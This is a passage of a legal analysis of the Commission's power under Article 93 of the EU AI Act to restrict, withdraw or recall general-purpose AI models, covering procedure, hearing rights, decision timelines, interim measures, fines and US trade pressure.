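If the evidence showed that a model was dangerous, the Commission would use Article 93 of the AI Act to take it off the market. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding provisions for stopping an AI system or service in only seven. Article 93 was the only one that applied to general-purpose models themselves.

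The article is short and sets no time limits. It also does not make clear whether the Commission must evaluate a model before withdrawing it, or whether a provider has to obey a "request".

### The three kinds of measure

Article 93, as reproduced on the European Commission's site, allows the Commission to request measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It lists three kinds:

| Clause | Measure | Further condition |
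| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Compliance | Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| (b) Mitigation | Steps to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level |
| (c) Withdrawal | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | None |

The compliance clause covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which are mostly paperwork. Article 53 requires providers to document their models, share information with the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Breaching these duties would rarely cause an emergency.

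Oddly, the compliance clause does not mention Article 55, which sets extra duties for models with systemic risk. If the provider of such a model had poor cybersecurity, the Commission could fine it for the breach, but could request better safeguards only under the mitigation clause, which requires it to evaluate the model first. In theory, withdrawing a dangerous model could therefore be quicker than having the provider fix it.

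The Commission could try to avoid the need for an evaluation by requesting a restriction, under which the provider would stop supplying the model in the EU without a particular safeguard. The provider might reasonably object that this is really a mitigation measure, which needs an evaluation. The Commission could reply that the provider is free to stop supplying the model instead of adding the safeguard.

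The withdrawal clause covers any general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk. The Commission could therefore request the withdrawal of a dangerous model without first designating it as one with systemic risk.

The Commission would normally have to choose the mildest measure that works, so it should consider a restriction before a withdrawal. In practice, a restriction may have the same effect as a withdrawal. The US order behind the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Before restricting a model to certain customers, the Commission should ask the provider whether it can tell those customers apart from others.

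Article 93 also sets no rules on how long a measure lasts or how a withdrawn model could return to the market. The Commission would do well to state in its request which safeguards would be enough for the model to return. This would make the measure easier to defend as proportionate and give the provider a reason to cooperate.

### Whether withdrawal requires an evaluation

Only the mitigation clause mentions an evaluation. The legislators left that condition out of the next clause, which covers withdrawal, so the simplest reading is that the Commission can withdraw a model without an evaluation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes recalling a model after a serious incident as being at the Commission's discretion.

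Requiring an evaluation would also have strange results. A provider could block a withdrawal by refusing access to its model. It would risk a fine, but the model would stay on sale in the meantime. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model without systemic risk only if the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance. If the provider's own records proved a serious breach, the Office would have no grounds for an evaluation, and the Commission could not withdraw the model.

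The precautionary principle could also justify withdrawing a model without an evaluation, at least if the Commission would let the model return once tests showed it was safe. The principle allows EU authorities to act against a serious risk before scientists have confirmed it. The Future of Life Institute (2026) relied on it when supporting the Commission's power to order interim measures. But the Commission would still need some scientific basis for its concern.

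The opposite reading relies on the structure of the article. If the Commission needs an evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern before it can request a new safety filter, it would be strange if it could remove the whole model without either. The Commission could then also avoid the condition in the mitigation clause by threatening to withdraw a model unless the provider agreed to add the filter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that the legislators designed the powers to request information, evaluate models and request measures to "escalate in sequence".

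Proportionality supports this reading too. It is a general principle of EU law, and Article 93 also includes it through the words "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would have to explain why a milder measure was not enough. To show that better safeguards would not have solved the problem, it would usually need to test how the model behaves with them.

The first reading seems legally more convincing, but the second is a better guide to what the Commission should do when it has time. A court would probably not annul a withdrawal merely because the AI Office had not formally evaluated the model, but it would expect evidence of similar quality. This could come from the provider's own tests, an incident report, an outside laboratory, or tests that the Office ran through an ordinary customer account.

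The difference matters for speed, because even a narrow evaluation would probably take 6 to 20 days. If good evidence already existed, the Commission could save most of that time. Otherwise, it could request a restriction immediately, evaluate the model while the restriction was in force, and request a full withdrawal only if the tests confirmed the danger. The Commission would then have to defend two measures in court instead of one, but the restriction would be easier to justify than an immediate withdrawal.

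### Whether a "request" is binding

A request under Article 93 appears to be binding, despite the word "request", because a provider that refuses it risks a fine. *Article 101*, on the European Commission's site, lists failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93" among the grounds for fining a provider, if the failure is intentional or negligent.

Article 93 uses the word "request" for both mitigation measures and withdrawal, but many commentators treat the power as binding. Perez writes that the Commission can "require" a provider to withdraw a model, and Cornelißen uses the German word for ordering. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) writes that the AI Office can "require" mitigation measures but "request" a withdrawal, a distinction that Article 93 does not make.

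A provider that wanted to resist could still point to differences in wording. Under Article 92, providers "shall" give access to a model when the Commission requests it, but Article 93 contains no such duty. Requests for information or access must also state their legal basis, purpose and deadline, while Article 93 does not specify what a request must contain. Article 93 uses the word "decision", the usual name for a binding act of the Commission, only for making a provider's commitments binding.

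These arguments would probably fail because of the fine, but the Commission can make them harder to use. It could adopt the request as a formal decision that gives its reasons, sets a deadline and mentions the fines. It should avoid the label "simple request", which it used for its questions to providers in August. A provider that received a withdrawal request under that label might reasonably wait for a second letter.

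Even a binding request is weaker than an order that regulators can carry out themselves. Under the rules for AI systems, by contrast, when a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it must require the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within a period the authority sets, up to 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system, as Perez explains.

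According to Gardhouse and colleagues, market surveillance authorities must in some circumstances "ensure" that a system leaves the market. These authorities can ask online service providers and other third parties to restrict access to the APIs through which customers use the system. Article 93 gives the Commission no such powers over models. If a provider refused to withdraw a model, the Commission could not switch it off, and Article 93 would not let it tell a cloud company to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michiel Luchtman, who writes that the Commission has the power of "compulsion" but needs national authorities to help it use physical coercion.

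The Commission would therefore depend on the provider to carry out the measure. A company with a large European business would probably comply and then challenge the request in court, because defying the Commission would be expensive and damage its relations with customers and regulators. A company that sells little in the EU would have less to lose by refusing. In an emergency, the threat of a fine is more useful than the fine itself, because the Commission must hear the provider before imposing one.

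For a provider's own chatbot, the Commission's powers over the system would be a useful backup if the provider ignored a request about the model.

### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. Cornelißen writes that a dialogue normally comes first, but the Act does not require one, so a provider could not challenge a withdrawal merely because the Office skipped it. The Act also allows a dialogue before an information request and another before a request for access to a model. The Office could therefore hold three rounds of talks before requesting a measure under Article 93, though in an emergency it should hold one at most.

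The Office also holds less formal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". These are its preferred first step for checking compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini, and they may intensify now that it has formal powers. They suit ordinary supervision, where a misunderstanding about paperwork is more likely than an immediate danger. They could also help in a crisis, because the Office would already know whom to call at the company.

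If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a risk at EU level, the Commission can adopt a decision that makes the offer binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end a case by offering to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law. Providers of other models can also make promises, but Article 93 does not allow the Commission to make those binding.

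The consequences of breaking a binding commitment are less clear. The European Commission's procedural regulation allows it to reopen closed fine proceedings in that case, and also if the requested measures prove ineffective, the provider gave misleading information, or the risk changes significantly. But Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure "requested" under Article 93, and a commitment offered by the provider is arguably not a requested measure. The Commission could avoid this problem by also requesting the promised measures, or by showing that breaking the commitment breached another duty, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risks.

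Dialogue saves time if the provider is willing to act. A provider that accepts there is a danger could switch off a model it hosts, or block the dangerous function, while the Commission is still drafting its request. Signatories to the Code of Practice have already promised to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its systemic risks are not acceptable. As Perez points out, each signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. The Office could use the talks to press it for a decision. Meta has not signed the Code, but Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 providers that have, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

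The provider's incident report may also speed up the talks. Gardhouse and colleagues note that providers of models with systemic risk must propose regulatory action in response to a serious incident. The Office would therefore start the talks with a proposal to accept, reject or tighten. The proposal would probably favour the provider, but it could show which measures the company considers technically possible.

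If the provider disputes the danger, dialogue causes delay. The model normally stays on sale during the talks, so the provider keeps earning from it and has little reason to hurry. The provider might offer a new safety filter, for example, and the Office would need to test it. If the filter failed, the provider could offer another. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office does not want a confrontation.

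A short deadline would deal with much of this problem. The Office could give the provider 24 or 48 hours to suspend or limit the model voluntarily, and prepare a formal request in the meantime. If the provider agreed, the two sides could negotiate permanent safeguards over the following weeks without leaving the public at risk. If it refused, the Commission would have lost a day or two at most, and could show a court that it had tried a milder approach first.

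A structured dialogue does not harm the Commission's chances of imposing a fine later. The Commission normally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose one. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, with a maximum of ten years in total, not counting any time the case spends in court. This helps if an investigation is slow, but it does not protect the public from a model that is still on sale.

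### Use of the power so far

The Commission has threatened to use Article 93 but is not known to have done so. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control. According to Cornelißen, he also said the Commission could evaluate models, demand mitigation and, "in extreme cases and where necessary", restrict, withdraw or recall them.

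He described withdrawal as a last resort, which fits the view that the Commission would normally evaluate a model first. But a spokesman's reply to a question does not commit the Commission to that order. He also made the power sound more direct than it is, since the Commission can only request that a provider remove a model and fine the provider if it refuses.

Cornelißen, citing the German news site heise, reports that the Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU. The Commission may well have known, but if it didn't, it would have to find out before making a request, since a provider needs to know exactly which versions to withdraw.

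Several other announcements followed, but none was a measure under Article 93. In mid-September, The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reported that the EU was demanding that companies prove they comply with safety rules in order to operate there. The Act does not require providers to get the Commission's approval before they release a model, although the report makes it sound like a licensing system. If a company already on the market failed to prove its compliance, the Commission would still have to use Article 93 to remove its model.

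On 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told members of the European Parliament that she would invite the main AI companies to talks about how the EU could support the industry's efforts "to pace the frontier", meaning to control how fast the most advanced AI develops (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). Under Article 93, the AI Office holds a structured dialogue with an individual provider before requesting a measure, so the talks she proposed were probably not one. The talks with OpenAI and Anthropic that Foo reported on 31 July were not one either, because the power did not yet apply.

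By early December, no measure, structured dialogue or binding commitments under Article 93 had been announced in the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that Euronews reported in October. A dialogue could have taken place in private, since Article 93 does not require the Commission to announce one. A withdrawal would be much harder to keep secret, because customers across the EU would notice that the model was gone.

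## Hearing the provider and adopting the decision

Before the Commission requests the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model, it must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to comment. It must also consult its own departments and get the other commissioners' agreement. Together these steps would usually take at least three weeks. In an emergency, the Commission could adopt the decision within a few days and hear the provider afterwards, as long as no commissioner delayed it.

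### The right to be heard

Article 94 of the AI Act, which Prighter's *Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* reproduces, is a single sentence. It applies Article 18 of an older law to the providers of general-purpose models "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. The older law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which governs how national authorities check products on the market. Under Article 18, the Commission must:

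- give the provider an "appropriate period" of at least 10 working days to comment before it takes a measure
- state the exact grounds for the measure
- send the measure to the provider without delay
- tell the provider how it can challenge the measure, and by when

The 10 working days are a minimum. If the case depended on months of test results, the provider could argue that an appropriate period would be longer. Article 18 doesn't give the provider a right to an oral hearing, so the Commission could take comments only in writing. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to reply.

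Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights similarly gives people the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them, to see their file, and to receive reasons for the decision. The European Commission's procedural regulation sets out how providers can see the file, but only in proceedings about fines. A provider facing a withdrawal would have to rely on the Charter itself, and could lose time arguing with the Commission about which documents it should get. The Commission could avoid most of this delay by sending its main evidence with the notice.

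When a model is dangerous because it can help someone build a weapon, stating the exact grounds could reveal which questions produced the dangerous answers. The provider needs to know this, but the Commission wouldn't want anyone else to, so it could put these details in a confidential annex.

Article 94 gives procedural rights only to the provider. Companies that have built products on the model could suddenly lose their business, but the article gives them no right to comment before the Commission decides. They might claim that right under the Charter, although the Commission could reply that its decision is addressed to the provider, not to them. It would still be sensible for the Commission to ask a few large customers, such as hospitals or banks, what would happen if the model became unavailable.

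Article 18 refers to "any measure, decision or order", so a provider might also demand 10 working days to be heard before the Commission requests access to its model, which would add two weeks to an evaluation. That demand would probably fail, because a request for access is a step in an investigation, and in competition cases the Commission doesn't have to hold a hearing before it demands information.

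### The 10 working days on a calendar

Under the procedural regulation, the period for comments starts on the working day after the notice. If the Commission notified a provider on Monday 1 March 2027, the provider would have from Tuesday 2 March to Monday 15 March to comment. The Commission could adopt its decision on 16 March at the earliest, 15 days after the notice.

Applying this rule to the hearing is an inference, since the 10 working days come from the 2019 regulation and not from the AI Act itself. But the EU's general rules on time limits also don't count the day of the event, so the result should be the same.

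Public holidays can make the period much longer. The examples below assume that the Commission closes on the Thursday and Friday before Easter, on Easter Monday, and from 24 December to 1 January, as it usually does.

| Notice | Last day for comments | Earliest decision | Days after notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 1 March 2027 | 15 March | 16 March | 15 |
| Monday 15 March 2027, before Easter | 1 April | 2 April | 18 |
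| Monday 14 December 2026, before Christmas | 6 January | 7 January | 24 |

National holidays could cause a dispute. The general rules don't count public holidays as working days in the member state or EU institution where someone has to act. A provider with its European office in Dublin might argue that it has to act in Ireland, where 17 March is a holiday. The Commission would be wise to add a day in such cases, because a provider that got nine working days instead of 10 would have an easy argument in court.

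The provider can ask for an extension, as it can with an information request. It can also answer early, but a provider that wants to keep its model on sale has no reason to.

### When urgency excuses a prior hearing

The Commission can skip the prior hearing if urgency makes it "not possible". The urgency must relate to health, safety or another public interest that the relevant law protects, which for the AI Act includes fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. A model that gave working instructions for a biological weapon would clearly justify skipping the hearing, and one that was manipulating voters days before an election might. A provider's failure to publish a summary of its training data would not be enough.

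If the Commission acts before hearing the provider, it must hear the provider "as soon as possible" afterwards and promptly review the measure. Article 18 does not specify a number of days for either step. The Commission could invite comments in the same letter as the decision, and it would struggle to justify a review that took longer than an ordinary hearing would have. If the provider complied, the model would stay off the market in the meantime.

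The EU's Court of Justice has long accepted that authorities may sometimes act before hearing the people affected. In *Dokter* (2006), it held that the Dutch authorities could take measures against foot-and-mouth disease without first hearing the farmers, as long as the farmers could challenge the measures and put their case properly later.

The later hearing must give the provider a real chance to respond to the evidence. In *Kadi* (2008), the court accepted that the EU could freeze the assets of a man suspected of financing terrorism without warning him, since he could have moved the money. But it annulled the freeze as it applied to him, partly because the EU had never told him the evidence against him. Surprise could matter for a model with public weights, because news of a coming withdrawal might lead people to download copies, but it matters less for a model that runs only on the provider's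 servers.

The court has been stricter when the authority had time to hear the affected party first. In 2011, it upheld the annulment of a decision that kept the assets of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, frozen. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, had not shown the group its new evidence before adopting the decision. The assets were already frozen, so the Council did not need to take the group by surprise, and the court did not accept that the matter had been too urgent for a hearing.

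None of these cases was about AI, but they suggest that a court would consider how quickly the Commission itself had acted when judging whether the case was urgent. If the Commission learned of a danger on Monday and acted on Thursday, a court would probably accept that it could not wait two weeks for comments. But if it had spent a month discussing the problem, the provider could fairly say that there had been time to ask for its views. After more than four months of questions and answers about the incidents of July 2026, the Commission would need new evidence that the case had become urgent if it suddenly withdrew an OpenAI or Anthropic model over them.

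The Commission could also rely on the urgency exception and still give the provider 24 or 48 hours to comment, although Article 18 doesn't provide for a hearing shorter than 10 working days. The provider might point out a factual mistake, such as a reference to the wrong version of the model, and the Commission would be able to show a court that it had heard the provider as far as it could. It could also use that time to ask the provider to suspend the model voluntarily.

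### Drafting and internal consultation

The Commission's 27 commissioners take decisions jointly and share responsibility for them. The AI Office would draft the decision, but it couldn't send it to the provider until the steps required by the Commission's Rules of Procedure, contained in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024), were complete.

Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, would have to approve the draft, because the rules require this for any politically sensitive act. The AI Office would then consult other departments, including the Legal Service, which checks whether the draft is lawful, and the Secretariat-General, which works for the president. The AI Office must also consult every department with a "legitimate interest", which for an American model would probably include the trade department.

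The departments normally have at least 10 working days to respond, and failing to answer in time counts as agreement. In exceptional and urgent cases, the AI Office can ask the Secretariat-General for a fast-track consultation, in writing or at a meeting. This normally takes at least 48 hours, and the notice period for a meeting excludes weekends and public holidays. The Secretariat-General can allow less time, so a consultation within a day is possible.

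In an ordinary case, the AI Office could consult the departments while the provider was preparing its comments. It would then have to revise the draft to address those comments. If it changed nothing, the provider might argue that the Commission had already decided before the hearing.

Translation should cause little delay. The decision must be ready in the language needed to notify the provider. If that version is missing in a written procedure, the Secretary-General must extend or suspend the procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably receive the decision in English, and the French company Mistral could expect it in French.

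### How the Commission adopts a decision

The commissioners could adopt the decision at a meeting. They normally meet once a week, and a commissioner must ask to put an item on the agenda at least nine working days before the meeting. The president can accept a late request or call an extraordinary meeting at any time. Commissioners can join by video in exceptional circumstances. The decision needs a majority of all commissioners, currently 14 votes, however many attend.

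They could also use a written procedure, in which all the commissioners receive the draft and it passes at the deadline unless someone intervenes. The deadline is normally at least five working days away, but the president can authorise an expedited procedure of three working days or an urgent one of less than three. The rules set no minimum for the urgent procedure, so it could presumably last a few hours.

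In a disputed emergency, the president would do better to call a meeting straight away than to use the written procedure, even though the written procedure looks faster. Any commissioner can stop a written procedure with a reasoned request, which the Secretary-General has to accept, and it restarts only if that commissioner withdraws the request. If the commissioner doesn't, the president can put the draft on the agenda of a meeting, where one commissioner can't block it. A written procedure also can't begin until the Legal Service and the other departments consulted have agreed, at least tacitly. The rules do not expressly make their agreement a condition for a vote at a meeting.

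| Step | Normal time limit | In an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearing the provider | At least 10 working days | After the decision |
| Consulting departments | At least 10 working days | 48 hours, or less with permission |
| Written procedure | At least 5 working days | Less than 3 working days |
| Meeting | Weekly, with requests 9 working days ahead | Whenever the president calls one |

Comments on the notice of 1 March 2027 would close on 15 March. If the AI Office revised the draft in two days and sent it to the commissioners on 17 March, a normal written procedure could end in an ordinary decision around 24 March, about 23 days after the notice. Consulting the departments only after the provider had commented would add about two weeks.

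In an emergency, two to five days from first draft to decision seems realistic: a day or two to write the draft, up to two days for the departments to review it, and a day for the commissioners to adopt it. The Commission could in theory do it all in one day, but poor reasoning would give the provider a better chance in court, so an extra day of drafting may be worth the delay. Work can continue through weekends and holidays because the rules require commissioners and staff to be on call.

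### Whether one person could sign the order

Third, the commissioners could let one commissioner act for all of them. If Virkkunen could sign a withdrawal herself, the Commission would save the time of a meeting or a written procedure. But the commissioners can give her a general power only for "management or administrative acts of a routine and recurring nature", and they can delegate only such acts to a senior official. Information requests might count as routine, but the first withdrawal of an AI model in the EU would not.

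Even with a general power, Virkkunen would first have to consider whether a decision was so politically important that all the commissioners should take it. If in doubt, she would have to ask the president. A decision about a well-known model would almost certainly be that important.

The commissioners can also empower one commissioner to act in a single case, after they have settled the substance at a meeting. For example, they could agree in principle to withdraw a model and leave Virkkunen to finalise the text with the president's agreement. This would help if a translation was late. Doing this before an ordinary hearing would be risky, because the provider could say that the Commission had already decided.

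No delegation of powers under the AI Act was publicly known by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the Commission keeps its registers of delegated powers on its intranet. It may well have delegated some routine steps, but it is safer to assume that all the commissioners would have to decide on a withdrawal.

### The Google fine that stalled for four days

The commissioners' joint responsibility lets those with other priorities object, and this has already delayed a decision against an American technology company. On 1 September 2025, the Commission was about to fine Google for abusing its position in online advertising. Crofts, Vasant and Hirst (2025) reported in *Google’s adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* that the decision was put on hold hours before the planned announcement. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, had opposed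 it, and Washington had lobbied against it. According to a commentary by MLex, President Ursula von der Leyen's team shelved the plan of Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner.

The fine seems to have been delayed because the EU was waiting for the US to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15% as part of a trade deal. Insurance Journal's *Google Adtech Fine on Hold as EU Awaits Lower US Car Duties* (2025) cites three people who linked the delay to the tariff cut.

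The Commission denied that Šefčovič had intervened, and said that the investigation was "still ongoing" and that "no decision has been taken" (Agence Europe, *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*). The second statement would also be true if he had stopped the decision at the last minute. On 3 September, Šefčovič himself said that using internal procedures was "nothing out of the ordinary" (Crofts, 2025, *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU’s Google fine*). It would be odd to say this if he hadn't used any, so the reports of his intervention are probably right.

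The Commission adopted its €2.95 billion fine against Google on 5 September. *Google fined EUR2.95 billion as EU adtech probe overcomes hiccup* (Crofts and Hirst, 2025) called this the second attempt. The four-day delay made little difference to a long competition case, but a similar delay could double the time needed for an emergency decision.

### US tariff threats since July 2026

The pressure has since become more open. On 21 July 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that 25 members of Congress had asked President Donald Trump to open trade investigations into the EU's digital policies. Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. According to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), Google had favoured its own services in search results and stopped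 app developers from steering users to cheaper offers outside its store. Google had 60 days to change these practices or face further fines.

Within hours, the US said the fine put its trade deal with the EU at risk and created "massive uncertainty" for American exporters (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). On 24 July, Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the president to impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices the US considers unfair. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" on the EU and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

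It is unclear whether the US formally opened that investigation. On 25 November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) announced findings against 14 economies under Section 301, but these concerned excess manufacturing capacity. The proposed tariff on the EU is 15%, the same as the ceiling in the 2025 trade deal. According to *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (冯, 2026), a hearing is due on 25 January 2027 and the tariffs could take effect in February or March. If the Commission withdrew an American model early in 2027, it would do so while the US was settling the EU's tariff rate.

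A withdrawal could anger the US government more than a fine would, because a company that had to withdraw its main model would lose its European sales, whereas Google can pay an €890 million fine and carry on. European businesses that depend on the model would also complain. But the US restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June on national security grounds, so it would find it harder to argue that removing a dangerous model was merely an attack on American companies.

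Commissioners must not take instructions from any government, and the effect on tariffs is not a reason under Article 93 to leave a dangerous model on sale. In practice, the effect of the pressure would probably depend on how strong the evidence was. Few commissioners would want to be responsible for a delay if the model had already helped someone carry out an attack. But if the evidence was a disputed set of test results, the trade commissioner could reasonably ask for more, and the decision could wait for weeks.

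Such a delay could also weaken the legal case. If the Commission held a decision back for two weeks because of trade talks and then adopted it without hearing the provider, it would struggle to explain why there had been no time for a hearing.

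## Interim measures in urgent cases

The Commission's closest equivalent to an emergency power is Article 5(3) of its procedural regulation, which allows it to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it has fully proved that the provider broke the law. The regulation adds no waiting period, so the Commission could issue an order as soon as the commissioners adopted it, probably two to five days after the first draft. But the Commission may have exceeded its authority by giving itself this power, and it is unclear whether it could fine a provider for ignoring an order. No interim measure against a model was publicly known by early December 2026.

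### What the Commission can order

A single sentence in the European Commission's regulation allows it to order interim measures "by decision" before opening the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine. These include measures that prevent a model from being made available on the market. The Commission doesn't have to evaluate the model, consult the AI Board or hold a structured dialogue first.

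*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) asked the Commission to confirm that the power also covers models already on sale. The final text doesn't say so, but the power almost certainly does cover them, because making a model available means supplying it commercially, and a company that sells access to a model supplies it every day. Blocking a model before release would be harder, because providers have few duties under the AI Act at that stage and so few ways to infringe it.

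The word "including" means that other measures are possible. The Commission could order a provider to switch off one function, stop accepting new customers or add a safety filter. Under Article 93, by contrast, it can request a mitigation measure such as a filter only after evaluating the model.

The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens fine proceedings, which Uuk called an arbitrary constraint. The Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, instead provide for interim measures once proceedings are under way. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, as Bloomberg reported it might, it would apparently lose the power to order interim measures over the same conduct. It could still use Article 93, and it could arguably order interim measures over a new infringement.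 When a model might need to come off the market quickly, the Commission should decide whether to order interim measures before it opens proceedings.

### Urgency and serious damage

The regulation doesn't define urgency. Presumably a case is urgent if serious harm could happen before the Commission finished an ordinary Article 93 procedure, which would take at least three weeks. CCIA Europe (2026), the European arm of a technology trade association, wanted to require the Commission to have evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission didn't add this test, so it would not have to show that an attack was days away as long as it could show that waiting was unsafe.

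The harm must be serious, but unlike EU competition law, the regulation doesn't require it to be irreparable. A model that could help criminals shut down hospital computers for a week might meet the condition even if the hospitals could later recover all their data.

The wording, though, refers to "serious damage to health, safety requirements, or other grounds" of public interest, and it makes little sense to speak of damaging a requirement. The drafters seem to have combined the Digital Services Act's wording with the urgency exception in the 2019 market surveillance regulation. The Swedish version, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces, has the same problem.

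The Commission could argue that only a risk to health has to involve serious damage, and that in other cases any urgent safety or public interest reason is enough. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would make it easier to ban a model for a minor risk to consumers than for a risk to someone's health. It would be safer for the Commission to show a risk of serious damage in every case.

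### A prima facie infringement

The Commission must also find a prima facie infringement of the AI Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. In *La Cinq* (1992), a competition case, the EU's lower court held that a prima facie finding doesn't require the certainty needed for a final decision. Internal test results, an incident report or a provider's failure to explain its safeguards might be enough.

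The infringement can be of any part of the Act, so a provider's refusal to answer an information request or give access to its model could itself be the infringement. This would help the Commission against a company that tried to delay an investigation by staying silent.

Interim measures would not help against a company that had followed the rules. Suppose a company tests a model thoroughly, has an outside laboratory check it, and files all the required documents. Two months after release, a researcher finds a way to make the model give working instructions for poisoning a city's water supply. Nobody could reasonably have found this method earlier. The model is dangerous, but the company hasn't obviously broken any rules.

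A company whose model has systemic risk must keep mitigating that risk. Leaving the model on sale unchanged after learning of the danger would probably be a prima facie infringement. An infringement is harder to show if the company reports the problem the same day and promises a filter within two weeks. The Commission would have to argue that proper mitigation meant suspending the model until the filter was ready. That argument seems reasonable for a danger on this scale, but the company could reply that the Act leaves it some choice in how to mitigate the risk.

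If the model has no systemic risk, the Act does not require the company to mitigate systemic risks. The company has already met its other duties, which are mostly paperwork. The Commission could designate the model as having systemic risk, but the extra duties would apply only from then on, and the company would need a chance to comply.

Article 5(3) doesn't expressly require the infringement to have caused the danger, so the Commission might try to rely on a minor breach, such as an incomplete summary of the training data. A court would probably still expect some connection between the breach and the danger, since removing a model because of a missing document would be hard to defend as proportionate.

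Article 93 is the better tool when a model complies with the Act but is still dangerous, because its withdrawal clause doesn't mention an infringement. Article 82 of the Act explicitly covers this situation for high-risk AI systems, allowing authorities to require action. Article 5(3) has no such rule for models.

### How long a measure lasts

Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for interim measures. In competition law and under the Digital Services Act, an interim decision applies for a specified period, which the Commission can renew if necessary. The Commission should do the same here, because an interim ban is meant to be temporary.

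Two months would be a sensible first period for interim measures. A narrow evaluation would take about 6 to 20 days and an ordinary withdrawal about 23 days, so the Commission could do one after the other in about 29 to 43 days, leaving some time for delays.

The Commission would need to use Article 93 to make an interim ban permanent, because fine proceedings can end only in a fine or in closure of the case, and neither would decide whether the model could return to the market. The regulation also doesn't specify whether an interim measure continues once fine proceedings open, so the Commission should specify this in the order.

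### Whether the provider gets a hearing

The regulation has no hearing rule for interim measures. Its hearing rules apply only after the Commission sends preliminary findings, which set out its case for a fine in writing. CCIA Europe complained that providers would have no right to be heard, and asked the Commission to add the hearing right from the market surveillance regulation.

Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers the right to be heard, and an implementing regulation can't take it away. A recital of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describes this right as a safeguard for when the Act's own procedural rights aren't enough (European Union). Most cases that justify an interim measure would also be urgent enough for the Commission to adopt the measure first and hear the provider afterwards.

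Access to the evidence is a bigger problem for the provider. The regulation prohibits access to the Commission's file until the Commission has sent preliminary findings, and an interim order would come before then. As with an ordinary withdrawal, the provider would have to rely on the Charter of Fundamental Rights to see the documents on which the ban was based.

### Whether the Commission can fine a provider for disobedience

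Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't clearly fill this gap. The text on the European Commission's site lists four grounds for fines, none of which mentions interim measures: infringing the Act, failing to answer information requests properly, refusing a measure "requested under Article 93", and refusing access for an evaluation.

The explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, is slightly broader. It says that fines should cover failure to comply with measures the Commission requests "in accordance with this Regulation", without limiting these to Article 93. Although a recital can help interpret an article, it can't add a new ground for fines. EU law also requires penalties to have a clear legal basis, so a provider would have a good defence if it were charged only with disobeying a measure outside Article 93.

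The Commission could instead fine the provider for the infringement that justified the order. If the provider kept selling the model after the order, the infringement would become longer and more serious, and the provider could no longer say that it was unaware of the problem. But the Commission would first have to prove the infringement fully. If the provider had in fact complied with the Act, the Commission would probably have no ground for a fine, even if the provider had ignored the order for months.

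Other EU laws avoid this difficulty. The Commission can fine a company that disobeys an interim decision up to 10% of its annual turnover in a competition case and up to 6% under the Digital Services Act, whether or not the Commission later proves the original infringement. Under both laws, it can also impose periodic penalty payments, which build up daily until the company complies.

Article 101 and the procedural regulation also mention periodic penalty payments, but neither creates a power to impose them. Uuk pointed out that the draft regulation gave no grounds, procedure or maximum amount, and asked the Commission to add them. The final version still has none of these. The references appear to have been carried over from other laws, and the Commission could not safely rely on them to threaten a provider with daily penalties.

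### From the March draft to the final text

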